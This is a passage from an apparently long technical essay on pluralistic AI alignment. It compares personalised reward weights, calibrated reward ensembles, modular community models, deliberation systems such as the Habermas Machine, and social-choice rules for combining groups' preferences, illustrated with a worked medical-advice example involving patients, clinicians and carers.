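Fitting a newcomer is much easier because the functions are already fixed. Each comparison gives K known differences, so only the K weights have to be estimated. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by asking about the pair of answers whose outcome is hardest to predict from the newcomer's earlier choices. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

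Their claim that about ten comparisons are enough is based largely on simulated users. In the PRISM test, the win rate over unpersonalised answers was 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. They also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each one's weights from 15 comparisons, and found that the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

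The few comparisons from a newcomer are only enough because many other people have already shaped the shared functions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m annotators making n comparisons each, and m large, it is approximately

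√[2g × (A/n + B) / m]

Here A is the average variation in the model's error within one person's comparisons, B is the variation between people, and g depends on the level of confidence required. If m stays fixed, collecting more comparisons from each person reduces the A term but not the B term, however large n becomes. A fixed budget is therefore best spread over as many people as possible.

### Whether the weights help with real people

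The large gain that Bose and colleagues reported from personal weights on PRISM doesn't hold up. They reported 71.0% accuracy in predicting people's choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as plain text. A model could therefore spot the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they formatted both alike, the method's accuracy in their tests fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from.

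In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) also retested the method on PRISM. The method scored 60.0%, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model and 61.8% for their own, more elaborate version.

Eldagla and colleagues then measured what personal weights contribute. They split each person's weights into an average shared by everyone and a personal deviation, then set the deviations to zero. For 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people outside the training data, fitting a deviation using between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat using the average weights.

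The method did detect strong differences in preferences. On simulated users with opposing tastes, a person's own weights beat a randomly chosen other person's by 40 percentage points. The method also recovered a disagreement that the researchers had planted in the PRISM data. It could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that change with the topic.

These tests were of individuals, and a group's module can draw on many people's comparisons, so group modules may still be useful. But the results suggest an easy check. Developers can set a group's deviation to zero, and if predictions of that group's choices get no worse, its module adds nothing to the pooled model.

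The weights are also hard to interpret. If they can be positive or negative, developers can mix the shared functions in any reversible way and adjust the weights so that every score stays the same. A weight of 0.7 on the third function therefore has no fixed meaning. A group can check its module's scores, but it can't read its own values from the weights as it could from a brief.

### When a new group cares about something else

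Suppose the developers learned two shared functions before any carers gave feedback, one matching the patients' row and the other the clinicians' row. Bose and colleagues require weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Patients and clinicians both score Q above R, so every permitted mixture of the two functions does too. The carers score R at 10 and Q at 2, but their module would still score Q above R, however many comparisons they supplied.

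*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* allows negative weights, which helps a little. Only differences between scores matter, so we can add a constant to the carers' row and find the closest fit by least squares. The best weights are about −1.1 on the patients' function and −1.9 on the clinicians'. These give scores of 7.5, 0.5, 8.5 and 1.5, compared with 6, 2, 10 and 0 in the true row. R now comes first, but S wrongly scores higher than Q. The weights also apply to every other question, so the carers' module will give lower scores to any answer that patients and clinicians both like.

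More comparisons from the carers can't fix this, because they only make the estimates of the same two weights more precise. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) state the general requirement that the rewards cover every aspect any stakeholder considers relevant. If a module has plenty of data but still predicts its own group's choices badly, its rewards may be missing something that group considers relevant.

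Starting from a good pooled model doesn't provide that coverage either. Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled feedback, then refitted its last layer to each new user with ten of that user's comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the original. Functions learned from feedback that recorded who made each choice predicted about 70% of the new users' choices. The users were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length.

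Developers can relearn the shared functions with the new group's data included, but this also changes every other group's module, so the modules can no longer be replaced separately. It is better to keep the old functions and add one that captures what the new group cares about. Existing groups can have a weight of zero on the new function until someone asks them about it. Developers can't keep adding functions indefinitely, however. Vamplew and colleagues note that most algorithms for training a policy on several rewards at once are efficient only for a few rewards, and that most work considers two to four.

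### Ensembles that need no named groups

All of these modules require developers to know who belongs to which group. Halpern and colleagues propose a method that doesn't. They learn an ensemble, meaning several reward functions with weights that sum to 1, and ask only that it reproduce how people divide. For two answers y and z, let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y, and let q(y, z) be the total weight of the functions that score y higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

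average of [q(y, z) − p(y, z)]² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers drawn from the base policy. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

In the worked example, the three groups' rows form a perfectly calibrated ensemble when weighted 45%, 35% and 20%. A single reward function is much less well calibrated because it has to favour one answer completely in every pair. The best one ranks the answers as the patients do, and its average squared error is 0.14 if all six pairs count equally.

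The main theorem is that an ensemble of order 1/ε reward functions is enough, however many people or questions there are. To see why, suppose we draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. The expected squared difference between the share of them who prefer y and the true share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such sample must have an error no larger than the average, so 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01.

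This proves that a small ensemble exists, but developers never observe people's full reward functions, so they can't sample them. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with every p(y, z) known.

The method is a step-by-step approximation. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who chose each answer, each later one learns from the error that remains, and the ensemble weights are readjusted after every addition. The tests used four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgments per comparison. In one of these, other reward models took the place of human annotators. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the theoretical limit for any single reward function, and the gains tapered off at around six.

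Another of their theorems shows that developers can remove extreme functions from an ensemble without losing too much calibration. A function's extremeness is how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person. This measure needs some care, because a function that represents a minority group scores as more extreme when fewer people share its preferences. The clinicians' row disagrees with a random person on 54% of pairs, compared with 36% for the patients' row. The theorem's threshold is at least twice the lowest achievable score, which would keep the clinicians' function, but a stricter threshold could remove the only function that represents them.

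The method needs no groups because the definition mentions only the overall shares. For the same reason, it can't recover the groups. These two ensembles list the answers from best to worst:

| Actual groups | An equally calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|
| 45%: P, Q, R, S | 35%: Q, R, P, S |
| 35%: S, Q, R, P | 35%: S, P, Q, R |
| 20%: R, P, Q, S | 20%: R, P, Q, S |
| | 10%: P, Q, R, S |

Both ensembles give 65% for P over Q, 80% for Q over R, and identical figures for the other four pairs. But in the second ensemble, Q is the first choice of 35%, although nobody actually ranks it first, and P's share of first choices falls from 45% to 10%. No function in the second ensemble ranks the answers as the clinicians do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine which answers people rank first.

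Such an ensemble preserves the amount of disagreement, but it isn't modular in the sense used here, because the clinicians have no part of it to inspect or ask developers to refit. It may be more useful inside a module whose group is already known.

### Disagreement hidden inside a module

A module can merge its members' preferences, just as pooled training merges the preferences of different groups. The crudest way to do this is to train the module only on the group's most common answer. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the groups' first choices are split.

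| Group | Weight | Most common first choice | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45% | P (60%) | Q (40%) |
| Clinicians | 35% | S (55%) | Q (45%) |
| Carers | 20% | R (55%) | Q (45%) |

Q is the first choice of 43% of people overall, compared with 27% for P. But if each module learns only its group's most common answer, the three modules end up with P, S and R, and Q is lost before any aggregation rule is applied. In this case, the modular design loses more information than a pooled count of first choices, which would still include Q.

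Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, define a group's opinion as the distribution of its members' answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models trained on the share of people choosing each option did substantially better than models trained only on the most common option.

A module's evaluation can also miss disagreement within the group. The survey test in *Modular Pluralism* checks whether the model's most probable answer is the group's most common one. A patients' module that gave P a probability of 100% would pass, even though 40% of patients prefer Q.

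Reward models have a similar fault when several annotators judge the same pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues describe as typical. If 60% of patients prefer P to Q, training on that share gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, while training on the majority label alone makes the gap as wide as the model allows. Keeping the shares is better, but the module still gives each answer only one score.

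A small calibrated ensemble for each group would retain more of the disagreement within that group. The patients' module, for example, could hold two or three reward functions, fitted to how patients divide on each comparison. Halpern and colleagues tested their method on whole populations of annotators, so its performance within a single group is not yet known. Using it this way would also require several members of the group to judge the same pairs.

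Lee and colleagues represent each person by a distribution over preferences instead of a single point. Someone whose choices are few or inconsistent gets a wide distribution, and when the shared functions differ on a pair, the predicted probability moves towards 50%. On PRISM, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by 68% compared with a pooled model, although accuracy rose by less than two points. The same method could make a divided group's module less confident, but it wouldn't show what each side wanted.

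If a module contains several reward functions, they should divide the group's existing weight between them, as the two halves of a split group would.

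## Combining the modules' written answers

Developers can combine scores by arithmetic, but many modules, such as community language models and written briefs, produce text, which can't be weighted and added in the same way. Most designs with such modules therefore pass the text to a large language model, which writes the reply. This method works even with commercial models whose parameters are secret.

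### Summarise, select or average

The plug-in design of *Modular Pluralism* has three modes, one for each kind of pluralism. In all three, each community model first generates a comment on the query.

In the summarising mode, which is meant to achieve Overton pluralism, the large model receives the query and all the comments in one prompt and writes a single reply. The model is told to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages", but not that the passages represent communities or how much each should count.

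In the selecting mode, which aims at steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best reflects a requested view and bases its answer on that comment alone. If a user asks for the carers' view and a carers' module exists, a simple lookup would be enough to find the right comment. The large model's judgement is needed when no module matches the request. In one test, for example, it had to answer as people of a given religion, education or income would, using only modules trained on political news and social media.

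In the averaging mode, which is designed for distributional pluralism, the large model answers a multiple-choice question once for each comment, giving a probability for every option. The system then averages these distributions, using weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Averaging is the only mode with a stated rule, but the large model still produces every distribution. Suppose the medical assistant's large model is so cautious that, for every comment, it puts half of the probability on the group's favourite answer and half on S, the referral. The weighted average is then 22.5% for P, 10% for R and 67.5% for S, although the clinicians, who favour S, have only 35% of the weight. In effect, the large model holds half of the weight and the groups share the rest. Modules that output their own probabilities would avoid this.

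### What the experiments found

*Modular Pluralism* tests its six community models with six large models, from Llama 2 (7B) to ChatGPT, on four datasets. To evaluate the summarising mode, the researchers took situations with a known list of relevant values and counted how many of those values the reply reflected. They did this with a natural-language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. Coverage rose by an average of 68.5% in relative terms. It was 27.8% higher for Llama 2 (13B) and 50.3% higher for ChatGPT than with the strongest alternative, which was sometimes just an instruction to reflect diverse values.

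The selecting mode helped the large model classify whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy, which counts the three classes equally, was 68.7%, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative. The averaging mode reduced the distance between answers and national surveys by 14.9% on average. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from modules trained mostly on American sources.

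The researchers then added one module at a time to fill this gap. A module trained on texts about Asian cultures reduced the distance to survey answers from Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and an African module reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same. The gains were modest but didn't require retraining anything else.

Adding modules can also make some results worse. When the researchers combined the political modules with one for each continent, value coverage rose from 15.0% to 24.8% with Llama 2 (13B) and from 29.0% to 37.8% with ChatGPT. But the selecting mode then matched US survey respondents less well, perhaps because the large model had more unsuitable comments to choose from.

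### How much of each comment survives

The summarising mode only represents the groups if the large model uses what their modules wrote. *Modular Pluralism* tests this, and the results are worse than its description of the models as "generally faithful" suggests. On average, the final reply reflected only 51.2% of the modules' comments. The large model had added 33.8% of the reply's sentences itself, since none of the modules' comments implied them.

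The first figure can overstate how much of each comment the reply kept. A comment counted as reflected if it implied at least one sentence of the reply, so a comment that made five points could lose four of them and still count. The check may also miss views that the reply merged. Neither group's comment alone implies a sentence such as "patients want instructions, while clinicians want a referral", so the check could treat that sentence as new and both comments as missing. The true loss could therefore be larger or smaller than measured.

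Either way, the large model decides which comments to keep and what to add, so it acts as an aggregator, although the design doesn't acknowledge this. *Modular Pluralism* treats added content as a benefit because it may supply views that the modules lack. That is reasonable if the aim is a broad answer. But if patients, clinicians and carers are meant to have agreed shares of influence, the large model acts as a fourth group with no stated weight. There was also an unplanned difference between modules, with comments from those trained on social media surviving more often than comments from those trained on news (57.7% against 44.7%).

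Later work on health questions points to the same weak step. In *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), the six comments together covered 47.84% of the relevant values, but the final replies covered only about 15–25%, depending on the large model. Some of this gap is due to length, because the test examines one sentence at a time and six comments have more chances to match a value than one short reply. But Shetty and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the large model's bias towards comments in certain positions in the prompt. A developer could therefore change a group's influence by listing the modules in a different order.

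They also found that simply instructing the model to reflect diverse perspectives, without modules, covered more values than the modular system on all eight aligned models, by 2.9 to 18.4 percentage points. The modular replies were shorter than the instructed ones on every model, so length again explains part of the gap.

Zhong and colleagues replace the community models with stakeholder roles generated for each question, but keep the summarising step. On the original *Modular Pluralism* test, these roles raised coverage from 22.2% to 30.0% with Llama 2 (13B). On health questions, however, ChatGPT covered 26.7% of values on its own and 21.1% with the generated roles. The design is also less modular than the original, because a clinicians' association, for example, can't correct a clinicians' module that exists for only one question.

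Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) defend the general idea in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, arguing that a single model underrepresents a diverse population and that more training can't easily fix this. The health results don't refute that argument, but they show that adding models isn't enough if one model then rewrites all their answers.

### Drafting a statement and voting on it

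Another approach lets a language model write but takes the choice away from it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground on political questions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a process with these steps:

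1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked voting rule picks a winner from these predictions.
5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

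In the experiments, participants also ranked the leading drafts themselves. The predicted rankings work like modules because each represents one person and the vote combines them by a known rule.

People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had been trained and offered a bonus, but they weren't professionals. After the full process, groups were less evenly split, and the gap between the shares of a group on either side of an issue had widened by about eight percentage points. People who only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

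Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much influence minorities had, by placing each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 after the round of criticism. Some people will welcome this extra protection for minorities, but nobody deliberately chose how large it would be. The vote had an explicit rule, but the drafting and criticism around it still changed how much influence each group had. Tessler and colleagues measured that change, which is an advantage over *Modular Pluralism*.

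Removing parts of the system showed that the predicted vote mattered more than the quality of the drafting in producing statements that people endorsed, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers. The paper also describes two ways the vote can still be unfair. The reward model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. The vote is also limited to the drafts it receives, and the original system did nothing to make them diverse beyond removing exact duplicates.

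Good drafting can still help by adding an option. In the worked example, a mediator might propose that the assistant ask which medicine it is, explain how to stop if that is safe, and refer the user to a doctor otherwise. Suppose patients, clinicians and carers score this answer 8, 8 and 7. Its weighted average is 7.8, compared with 6.05 for P, and its lowest score is 7, compared with 4 for R. The utilitarian and maxmin rules pick different answers from the original four, but both would pick this one.

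In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) formally define a middle ground for stakeholders who state which of two options they prefer. They prove that there may be no middle ground, or more than one. If there are several, someone still has to choose.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a system rewarded for endorsement may produce short, bland statements when it has to please hundreds of people. They suggest working in stages. For example, 1,000 residents could first seek agreement at 100 virtual tables of ten, and then clusters of tables could seek agreement with each other. People could inspect the statement at each stage. But a minority spread thinly across the tables might lose at every table, and its view would then be missing from the second stage, much as Q disappeared when each module learned only its group's most common answer.

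### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice represents a group's opinions with several statements instead of forcing everyone into one. The system in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) took free-text opinions from 100 people and produced five statements. It uses a language model to write statements that many people might support and to predict whether a given person would agree with a given statement. A voting rule then picks a set that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

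One such standard is justified representation. With five statements, if a fifth of the participants would all agree with the same statement, the final set must contain a statement that at least one of them agrees with. In the worked example, patients (45%) and clinicians (35%) are each large enough to qualify for this protection with three statements, but carers (20%) only qualify with five. A developer who shortens the list to fit a phone screen could therefore remove the carers' protection without changing the rule.

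A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents PROSE, which uses GPT-4o both to write answers and to predict who would support them. Writing is harder, so PROSE generates many candidates and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters. This protects against poor drafts, but the selection still relies on GPT-4o's predictions of support.

### Agents that stand in for people

People write their own opinions in these systems, but Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents write opinions for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that interview their users, keep notes, and later join discussions while the users are away. Each agent writes an opinion, can propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposals. A voting rule then picks the winning statement.

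They compared this with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the same opinions from ten discussions. For each agent, two language models judged whether a statement represented the user better than a plain summary did. The models also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows four of the methods, with the GPT judge's result first and the Claude judge's second.

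| Method | Preferred to plain summary | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary by one model | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Summary by one model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents propose statements and vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Both judges rated letting agents propose and vote as the most representative method. But voting alone doesn't explain its success, because when one model had written all the candidates, the one that won the vote did worse than a plain summary. The statements the agents voted on had also built up over weeks of activity, which may have helped them.

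Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how well a statement represents people and how actionable it is. The evidence for this depends heavily on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific summary as poor at representing people, while the Claude judge rated it almost as representative as the voted statement and about twice as actionable. No users judged the statements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

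The agents also resembled each other more than their users probably did. Opinions that agents wrote without a new interview on the topic were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after one (0.649), although there were only 33 opinions in the second group. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote. Even a system with a separate agent for each person and a sound voting rule can lose differences between people's views before the vote, because similar language models write all the opinions.

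In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) count an agent as a faithful representative if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. They show that developers can fine-tune language models towards this goal. Testing an agent this way requires many different questions, though. In the worked example, a carers' agent could badly misstate what carers want by scoring R at 4 instead of 10, and it would still pass the test on this question because the utilitarian rule would still pick P.

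### Negotiation between agents

In some designs, the agents debate until they agree instead of voting. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, ran 600 debates in which two agents divided intensive-care beds and other hospital resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, using documents it could look up. The other either had no framework or was instructed to discriminate by characteristics such as race and age. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final allocation.

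Chaki and colleagues argue that the joint result can be fairer than what either agent would have chosen alone. But they score the two agents' final allocations separately, and these remained far apart, so the hospital would still have to choose between them. When the first agent followed the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off, its allocation gave the worst-served patient an average of 59% of the types of resource they needed, compared with 6% under the discriminating agent's allocation. Against an opponent without a framework, the first agent's figure was 67%, so facing a biased opponent seems to have made its own allocation worse.

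*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) reviews other problems with negotiation in ordinary language. Agents that speak first or argue more fluently can have too much influence, and it can be hard to tell afterwards why the group settled on a result. The paper proposes that each agent submit a ranked list to a voting rule instead.

Forster and colleagues also describe a direct comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to increase overall utility. The comparison included only one voting method. The possible benefit to marginalised groups is a weak reason to prefer mediation, since a developer who wants to protect a small group can give it more weight or use the maxmin rule, and everyone can then see how much protection the group gets.

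### When a summary is enough

A summary suits users who want to understand a dispute and decide for themselves. If someone asks the medical assistant why patients and doctors disagree about stopping a medicine, a fair account of each side answers the question. Leaving out the carers' views would be a mistake, but nobody has to decide whether those views take priority over the clinicians'.

A group statement can serve a similar purpose before a decision. Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse one because it records a settled disagreement, or facts that everyone accepts and can use in later proposals. However, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas didn't say deliberation should aim at consensus. The risk is greatest when the system hides a disagreement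 that people need to resolve.

That happens when the system has to act, or when the user needs to know what to do tonight. Everyone might approve of "This is an important decision that deserves careful thought," but it doesn't tell the patient whether to keep taking the pills. A longer summary doesn't help much either, because it still has to include or omit instructions for stopping.

It is safer to apply the rule first and let the language model write up the result. If the groups have agreed on the utilitarian rule, it picks P, and the model writes a full answer that also gives the clinicians' reasons for preferring a referral. The weights then determine the decision, and the model controls only the wording. Low and colleagues similarly suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. The groups would need to check the rewritten version, because added detail can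 change what they agreed to.

The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues opens with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over how much waiting time, age and medical urgency should matter. Each kidney can go to only one person, so a balanced account of their views wouldn't have been enough. The process took 20 years and ended in a formula that weighs ten variables.

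## Combining scores, probabilities and parameters

When modules produce numbers, developers can combine them with a formula, much as the kidney rules weigh ten variables, so no language model has to interpret what a group meant. They can apply the formula to the modules' scores, the output probabilities of policies trained for each group, or the parameters of the trained models. Some of these designs keep a separate policy for each group but behave exactly like a single model trained on an averaged reward.

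### Three rules on the same scores

The utilitarian rule compares weighted averages, the maxmin rule compares lowest scores, and the Nash rule compares weighted geometric means. A weighted geometric mean is the product of the groups' scores, each raised to the power of that group's weight, so Q gets 6^0.45 × 7^0.35 × 2^0.20 = 5.08.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6.05 | 5.55 | 5.20 | 3.50 | P |
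| Nash | 4.03 | 5.08 | 4.80 | 0 | Q |
| Maxmin | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | R |

P falls behind Q under the Nash rule because clinicians gave P a 1, and a very low score lowers a product more than an average. The maxmin rule doesn't use the group weights, so it would give carers the same protection even if they were 1% of the population.

A developer doesn't have to pick one of these three. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, α. With group weights added, the combined score of an answer is

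(1/α) log Σ wᵢ exp(α rᵢ)

where rᵢ is group i's score and wᵢ its weight. As α approaches 0, this becomes the weighted average. When α is negative, exp(α rᵢ) is largest for the group with the lowest score, so that group has the most effect on the sum. As α approaches −∞, the formula returns the lowest score.

| α | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.05 | 5.55 | 5.20 | 3.50 | P |
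| −0.1 | 5.24 | 5.37 | 4.95 | 2.50 | Q |
| −1 | 2.05 | 3.56 | 4.22 | 0.43 | R |

Q overtakes P at an α of about −0.08, and R overtakes Q at about −0.54. If the groups scored answers from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, these thresholds would be about −0.8 and −5.4, so a value of α can't be interpreted without knowing the scale.

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a related family that raises the scores to a power. The family runs from the utilitarian rule through the Nash rule to a version of maxmin that breaks ties by the next-lowest score. It is the α formula applied to the logarithms of the scores.

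They also give a small example of how pooling comparisons loses information that separate scores keep. Suppose half of the users score answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other half score them at 0, 1 and 0.9. Every pair of answers splits the users evenly, so a model trained on the pooled comparisons rates all three answers equally and picks at random. With the separate scores, all three rules pick C, which nearly satisfies everyone.

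### The units of each group's scores

All these rules assume that a 6 from patients means the same as a 6 from carers. The next table changes the clinicians' scale but not their preferences.

| Rule | Original scores | Clinicians' scores doubled | 10 added to clinicians' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | P (6.05) | Q (8.00) | P (9.55) |
| Nash | Q (5.08) | Q (6.48) | P (9.34) |
| Maxmin | R (4) | R (4) | P (6) |

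Doubling one group's scores doubles its weight in the average, which moves the utilitarian choice from P to Q. The doubling doesn't affect the Nash choice, because every answer's product grows by the same factor. Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't affect the utilitarian choice, but it changes the other two. Once the constant raises the clinicians' lowest score to 11, their dislike of P has little effect on those two choices.

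In practice, scores from different groups' reward models are hard to compare. Bradley–Terry fitting uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of those differences depends on how much a group's members agree. If two groups care equally about an outcome, the more united one still gets larger differences and so has more influence on an average.

Developers can normalise the scores, for example by rescaling each group's row so that its worst answer gets 0 and its best gets 10. In the example, this changes only the clinicians' row, to 0, 6.7, 3.3 and 10, and P still wins with 5.70 against 5.43 for Q. P also wins if developers instead divide each row by its standard deviation. Either method would cancel the effect of doubling all of a group's scores.

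Stretching the rows assumes that the difference between the best and worst answers matters equally to every group, but clinicians may think P is dangerous while carers merely find S unhelpful. Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument for weighted averages, doesn't help here because it doesn't determine how one group's units compare with another's.

The result also depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose developers add a fifth answer, a flat refusal to discuss the medicine, which patients would score at −10 and the other groups would score within their existing ranges. Normalising then compresses the patients' other scores to 10, 8, 7 and 5. Q's average rises to 6.33, just ahead of R, while P stays at 5.70. The new answer had no chance of winning, but it changed the winner by shrinking the differences between the patients' other scores.

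Zhong and colleagues subtract each group's lowest score before multiplying, following the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. Doubling or shifting a group's scores then doesn't affect the choice. In the example, Q wins with 4.82, R gets 4.34, and P and S get zero. But every group's last choice gets zero, so each group has a veto, however small its weight. With many groups and few answers, every answer may be some group's last choice.

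Another possible zero point is the score that each group would expect from a reference policy. If that policy picked one of the four answers at random, the expected scores would be 5 for patients, 5.5 for clinicians and 4.5 for carers. No single answer gives all three groups more than that. A policy that gives answer Q two thirds of the time and answer R the rest of the time does, with expected scores of 5.3, 6.0 and 4.7. Varying the answers can therefore make a bargain possible.

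### Multiplying policies merges the groups

Developers don't always have scores to combine. Direct preference optimization, for instance, gives them only a policy for each group. In that case, they can multiply the policies' probabilities or average them.

Suppose each module is the ideal policy for its own group's reward, trained with the same β and from the same base policy:

moduleᵢ ∝ base × exp(β rᵢ)

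Now raise each module's probabilities to the power of its group weight and multiply:

Π moduleᵢ^wᵢ ∝ base^(Σ wᵢ) × exp(β Σ wᵢ rᵢ) = base × exp(β × weighted average reward)

The last step works because the weights sum to 1. The constants that scale each module's probabilities are the same for every answer, so they cancel when the product is scaled to sum to 1. The right-hand side is exactly the policy that developers would get by averaging the three rewards and training a single model on the result.

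So developers could train three policies on separate servers, multiply their outputs, and get the behaviour of one model trained on one averaged score. The design still has advantages, because they can replace the clinicians' policy or change the weights without retraining anything else, and the result follows the scores, unlike the result of pooling comparisons. But it protects a minority no better than the utilitarian rule does. This is fine if the groups agreed to that rule, but it would be misleading to tell them that separate policies would keep their views separate.

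*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity in a method called multi-objective decoding. There are too many possible replies to multiply probabilities for each one, so the method multiplies the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and picks the token with the highest product. This is an approximation, because the best next token doesn't always lead to the best complete answer. The models must share a tokenizer, meaning that they divide text into the same tokens, but they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one. All the models have to run at once, which takes more memory.

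### Averaging policies keeps them apart

Averaging gives a different result. The table uses β = 0.5 and a base policy that gives the four answers equal probability.

| Policy | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' module | 84% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Clinicians' module | 1% | 17% | 4% | 78% |
| Carers' module | 12% | 2% | 86% | 1% |
| Multiplied | 37% | 29% | 24% | 10% |
| Averaged | 40% | 12% | 20% | 28% |

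Multiplying the modules' probabilities gives S, the clinicians' favourite, 10%, while averaging them gives it 28%. This is because the patients' or carers' module can keep an answer's product low by giving it a probability near zero, but the clinicians' 78% adds 27 points to the average for S regardless of the other modules' probabilities. The difference between the methods grows with β. At β = 5, averaging gives P, S and R almost exactly 45%, 35% and 20%, which is the distributional pluralism described earlier, while multiplying gives P 91% and S almost nothing.

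A theorem by Park and colleagues places both multiplying and averaging probabilities in the α family. If each group's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, multiplying corresponds to α = 0 and averaging to α = 1. Positive values of α give more weight to high scores, so averaging moves away from the maxmin rule and protects what a group most wants. Negative values instead protect a group from what it most dislikes. Developers who promise to "protect minorities" should say which of these they mean.

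Averaging whole answers is simple in practice. The system picks a module at random, with probabilities equal to the group weights, and that module writes the entire reply. Averaging the modules' probabilities one word at a time is riskier, because a reply could combine the beginning of the patients' module's answer with the end of the clinicians' module's answer.

Critics can fairly say that averaging preserves the groups' preferences only across many replies, because each reply still comes from a single group's module. A patient whose reply comes from the clinicians' module will usually get S, which patients score at 0. Averaging also produces Q, the compromise, less often than multiplying does.

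The usual defence of a lottery is that when people have competing claims to something they can't share, equal chances treat them equally. A fixed rule that always picks P gives clinicians nothing they want, on this question or any similar one, while a weighted draw gives each group a chance in proportion to its weight. This defence is most convincing when the stakes are low or the claims are about equally strong, and less convincing for medical advice, where a patient's condition should determine the reply.

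A lottery doesn't have to be between favourites, though. Under the averaged policy, patients, clinicians and carers get average scores of 5.5, 4.8 and 4.7. A policy that selects P 6% of the time, Q 54% and R 40% gives each group an average of 5.44. Patients lose about a tenth of a point, and the other two groups gain more than half a point each.

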